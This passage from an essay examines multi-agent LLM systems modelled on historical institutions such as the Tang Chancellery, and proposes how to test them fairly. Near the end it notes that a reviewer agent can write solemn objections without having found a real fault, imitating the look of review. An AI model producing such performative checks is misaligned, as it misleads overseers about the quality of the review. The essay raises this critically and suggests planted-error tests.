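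The agent version of the American system omits an important link from rejection back to revision. A rejection at any of five gates ends the task, whereas Congress can override a president's veto with a two-thirds majority in both houses or pass a revised bill. President Clinton, for example, vetoed welfare reform twice before signing a third version in 1996. Ending the task has some historical basis, since Congress has overridden only a little over 110 of about 2,600 presidential vetoes. But it fits poorly with the paper's own definition of a gated pipeline, in which rejected work goes back for revision.

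Allowing one revision at each gate might have raised the American system's PinchBench score with MiniMax from 43% to about 82%, by a rough calculation, and moved it from seventh place to third. The actual score is consistent with five gates that each let through about 86% of the work. If revised work had the same chance of passing, each gate would let through about 98%, and all five together about 91%. The estimate assumes that the quality of the finished work stays the same, and it is optimistic because some plans would fail again for the same reason. Still, a different reading of the US constitution could have made the system look nearly as good as the Tang system.

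A model of the Mongol Empire built from six prompts has to leave things out, which is defensible if the researchers choose the simplification before seeing any scores. Flexibility in such choices can affect results even when everyone acts in good faith. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't.

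The remedy is for researchers to ask two or three historians to translate the institution into an agent design separately, without telling them how earlier versions performed, and to test all the defensible versions. If the pipeline and council versions of the Mongol Empire get very different scores, the researchers can report a result for each design, but not for "the Mongol Empire".

### Why are a few famous cases not enough?

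Designers tend to choose institutions that people already admire. Later ages saw Taizong's reign as a time of ideal government, according to a history of China quoted in McMullen's (2013) review of a book about him. A sample of admired reigns can't show whether the same offices worked under ordinary rulers. CivAgent includes failures such as the Qin, but its 57 states don't solve the problem if the author can choose a different lesson for each.

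Archaeologists and political scientists have a better method for finding general patterns. In *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*, Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026) compared 40 cases from 31 places, counting some places at more than one date. They scored each case on 27 indicators, such as whether the ruler's house was more than five times the size of an average one, whether large groups could gather in an open space, and whether office passed down a family line. From these they calculated an autocracy score between 0 and 6.

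Athens and republican Rome scored as fairly democratic, but so did Teotihuacan in Mexico and Mohenjo-daro in the Indus Valley. Population accounted for only 11% of the variation in autocracy, while the government's reliance on revenue sources such as mines, war booty and royal estates accounted for 54%. A likely reason is that rulers who need taxes from ordinary people have to bargain with them. Part of what kept real assemblies powerful may therefore have been the government's dependence on taxes, which a designer who copies only an assembly's structure would leave out.

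The comparison has limits, which Feinman and colleagues mostly acknowledge. They chose cases they knew well, scored their own cases and revised the indicators as they went, although they also checked one another's work. Rome appears at seven dates, so it makes up more than a sixth of the sample. A correlation also doesn't show that royal mines caused autocracy.

Errors in coding historical data can also undermine a conclusion. A 2019 paper in *Nature* used a database of 414 past societies to argue that belief in moralising gods appeared after societies became complex. Critics found that the paper had treated missing evidence of such gods as evidence of their absence, and that its conclusion depended on this. It was retracted in 2021. Feinman and colleagues avoided this particular mistake by recording "no data" separately from "not present".

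A single case can give an agent designer an idea, but showing that review bodies generally reduce mistakes requires a sample chosen by a rule, such as every state in a region with surviving records of its decisions. Researchers would record whether each state had a reviewing office and, separately, how often the state reversed decisions that had turned out badly. Nobody seems to have built such a dataset for the institutions that developers copy.

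### Can a title change the result?

A model told that it is the Chancellery may imitate stories in its training text about officials admired for refusing, so the title may act as an extra instruction. Fei and colleagues gave every agent an "institutional persona" as well as a job and ran no version with neutral names, so their results combine the effects of both. Imitation of such stories might have contributed to the gate loop on Kimi, but MiniMax, also a Chinese model, filled the same office without looping.

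Names can change how people behave. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross had students play a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. The rules and payments were always the same, but about two thirds of the students cooperated at first when the researchers called it the Community Game, and about one third when they called it the Wall Street Game.

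Experiments on assigning roles to language models have given mixed results. Aobo Kong and colleagues, in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023), found that giving ChatGPT a suitable role raised its accuracy on a set of algebra problems from 53.5% to 63.8%. They suggest that the role prompted the model to reason step by step. Current models usually do this without a role. Mingqian Zheng and colleagues tested 162 roles on 2,410 factual questions in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2024). Adding a role generally didn't improve accuracy, and they could not reliably predict which role would help with a given question.

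Assigning a role can also make a model less accurate. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), Shashank Gupta and colleagues gave models identities such as a physically disabled person, and found that accuracy on some reasoning tests fell by more than 70%. All of these experiments used models that are now old, and none assigned roles from a Tang court. They suggest that a designer should expect a title to have some effect but shouldn't try to guess whether it will help or hurt.

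Titles are useful because one word can replace a page of instructions. If "Chancellery" makes an agent a better reviewer, the designer has no reason to drop it, but should know whether the improvement comes from the word or from the structure.

Four versions would be enough to separate the effect of the Tang structure from that of the court titles: the Tang structure and a plain pipeline, each with court titles and with neutral ones. If the Tang structure scores 60% and the pipeline 50% with either set of titles, the difference comes from the structure. If both score 60% with court titles and 50% with neutral ones, it comes from the titles. The neutral prompts have to keep every duty and every item on the reviewer's checklist, or the comparison will also measure the effect of missing instructions.

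### What happens when countries copy institutions?

Governments have copied one another's institutions for centuries, so there is some evidence about how well copying works. In *Development as Institutional Change* (2004), the sociologist Peter Evans criticised international lenders and advisers for promoting an idealised version of British and American institutions in poor countries, with little regard for local conditions. He called this form of copying institutional monocropping, after the practice of planting a single crop everywhere.

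The economist William Easterly found in *The Lost Decades* (2001) that income per person in the typical developing country grew by 2.5% a year between 1960 and 1979, but not at all between 1980 and 1998, when lenders were promoting such reforms. He also blamed higher interest rates, debt and slower growth in rich countries, so the figures don't show that the blueprint was at fault.

Evans preferred to let people work out their own arrangements through public discussion. One of his examples was Porto Alegre in Brazil, where residents helped decide how the city spent its money. By one widely cited count, the share of residents with sewers rose from 46% to 85% between 1989 and 1996. Other cities then copied the meetings, often without giving them much money to allocate, so even Evans's alternative could become a blueprint.

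In *Looking Like a State* (2013), Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews examine why failed reforms continue. They describe governments that adopt the outward form of successful institutions without the ability to do the work, and call this isomorphic mimicry, by analogy with harmless animals that look like dangerous ones. The appearance of reform satisfies donors and reduces the pressure for results. They also describe premature load bearing, in which a new institution gets a job it can't yet do and fails under the strain.

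Part of their evidence is how slowly states become more capable. At the rates they estimate, Haiti or Liberia would need thousands of years to match Singapore. This illustrates how slow progress is, but it doesn't show that mimicry is the cause. Uganda is a more direct example of mimicry. The monitoring group Global Integrity gave Uganda's anti-corruption laws 99 out of 100, but found a very large gap between the laws and what officials did.

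The best evidence comes from an experiment in Kenya by Tessa Bold and colleagues. They randomly assigned schools to receive an extra teacher on a short-term contract, under a programme that was the same on paper whether a charity or the government ran it. Test scores rose in the charity's schools, but the government's version had no measurable effect.

Agents are very good at imitating the look of an institution. A Chancellery agent can write a solemn objection in the style of a Tang official without having found a real fault, and someone reading the transcript may take it for careful review. A test with planted errors would show whether the agent finds real faults. The reviewer should start with plans for reports and review payments only after it has done well on those, so that it isn't given responsibility before it can handle it.

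The parallel holds only in part. Agents have no donors to impress, although their developers may want to attract users. A developer can also undo a failed design in minutes, whereas bad institutions are hard to remove from a country. Copying sometimes works, too. D. Eleanor Westney describes in *Imitation and Innovation* (1987) how Japan in the late nineteenth century modelled its police on those of Paris and its post office on Britain's. Both became effective, partly because the Japanese adapted them to local conditions. In later work, Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock recommend starting from a specific local problem and trying several small solutions. For agents, that would mean first reading the records of failed tasks, then adding a check where most of the mistakes happen.

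### What would a fair test look like?

Before running any experiments, a team that wants to know whether a Tang-style veto helps agents should publish a hypothesis that the results could disprove, such as "With the same token budget, the Tang structure with neutral names will complete at least 5 percentage points more tasks than a single agent." It should also fix the tasks, models, scoring and translation in advance, so that nobody can change them after a disappointing result.

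The team would then compare several versions:

| Version | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| Tang structure, court titles | The design as its supporters present it |
| Tang structure, neutral names | Whether the titles have an effect |
| Random structures with as many agents and links | Whether this arrangement is better than an arbitrary one |
| Tang structure without the link that returns rejected plans | Whether the veto has an effect |
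| Tang structure with a reviewer that rejects plans at random | Whether the reviewer's judgement helps, or only the second attempt |
| One strong agent that can plan, check its work and try again | Whether the task needs several agents |

Every version should have the same token limit. A low limit favours the single agent, so the team should repeat the test with a much higher one. The random reviewer should reject as many plans as the real one does, so that the planner gets the same number of chances to revise.

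To make the random structures, the team could keep the neutral prompts, shuffle the links and discard any arrangement in which the work can't reach the user. Nineteen random structures would be convenient, because a Tang structure that was no better than the others would still beat all nineteen one time in twenty. Each structure should be run once on the same tasks, because averaging several runs of the Tang structure alone would make it less likely than the others to score badly by chance.

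The main comparisons need many more attempts. When about half of the tasks succeed, 1,600 attempts per version, such as four runs each of 400 tasks, give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. By the same calculation, a single run of PinchBench's 23 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about 41 points or more. The team would learn less about other tasks from four runs of one task than from four different tasks, so it should choose varied ones. Graders shouldn't know which version produced the work.

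The team should also remove the other features one at a time, such as the requirement to give reasons for a rejection or the division into six ministries. Some features may work only together. For example, returning a plan and giving reasons for rejecting it may each achieve little without the other. So the team should test the pairs most likely to interact.

These results would matter differently for the four claims people make with the analogy. Someone who only borrows names needs very little evidence. Court titles are worth keeping if they help users remember which agent does what and agents score no better with neutral names.

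If the Tang structure with neutral names beat both the single agent and nearly all the random structures on new tasks, that would be some evidence that history is a good source of ideas, though only from one example. To show that history is a better source than business or automatic search, the team would have to collect ideas from all three and compare how many work.

Edict's claim to "real separation of powers" is about the mechanism, so supporting it requires a more specific pattern of results. Performance should fall when the team removes the return link or replaces the real reviewer with a random one. The benefit of review should also grow when the reviewer has evidence that the planner lacks, because review at the Tang court was supposed to work partly that way.

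The claim that an institution's historical record predicts how well its agent version will work is the hardest to support, and testing a single institution can't support it. Historians would first have to rate perhaps twenty institutions on how well they caught mistakes, without knowing how the agent versions performed. The team would then build and test all twenty. If institutions with better records produced better agent systems, with a rank correlation of at least about 0.45, the historical record would have some predictive value. The twenty would have to include institutions that caught mistakes badly, because testing only the successful ones can't show that the others would have done worse.
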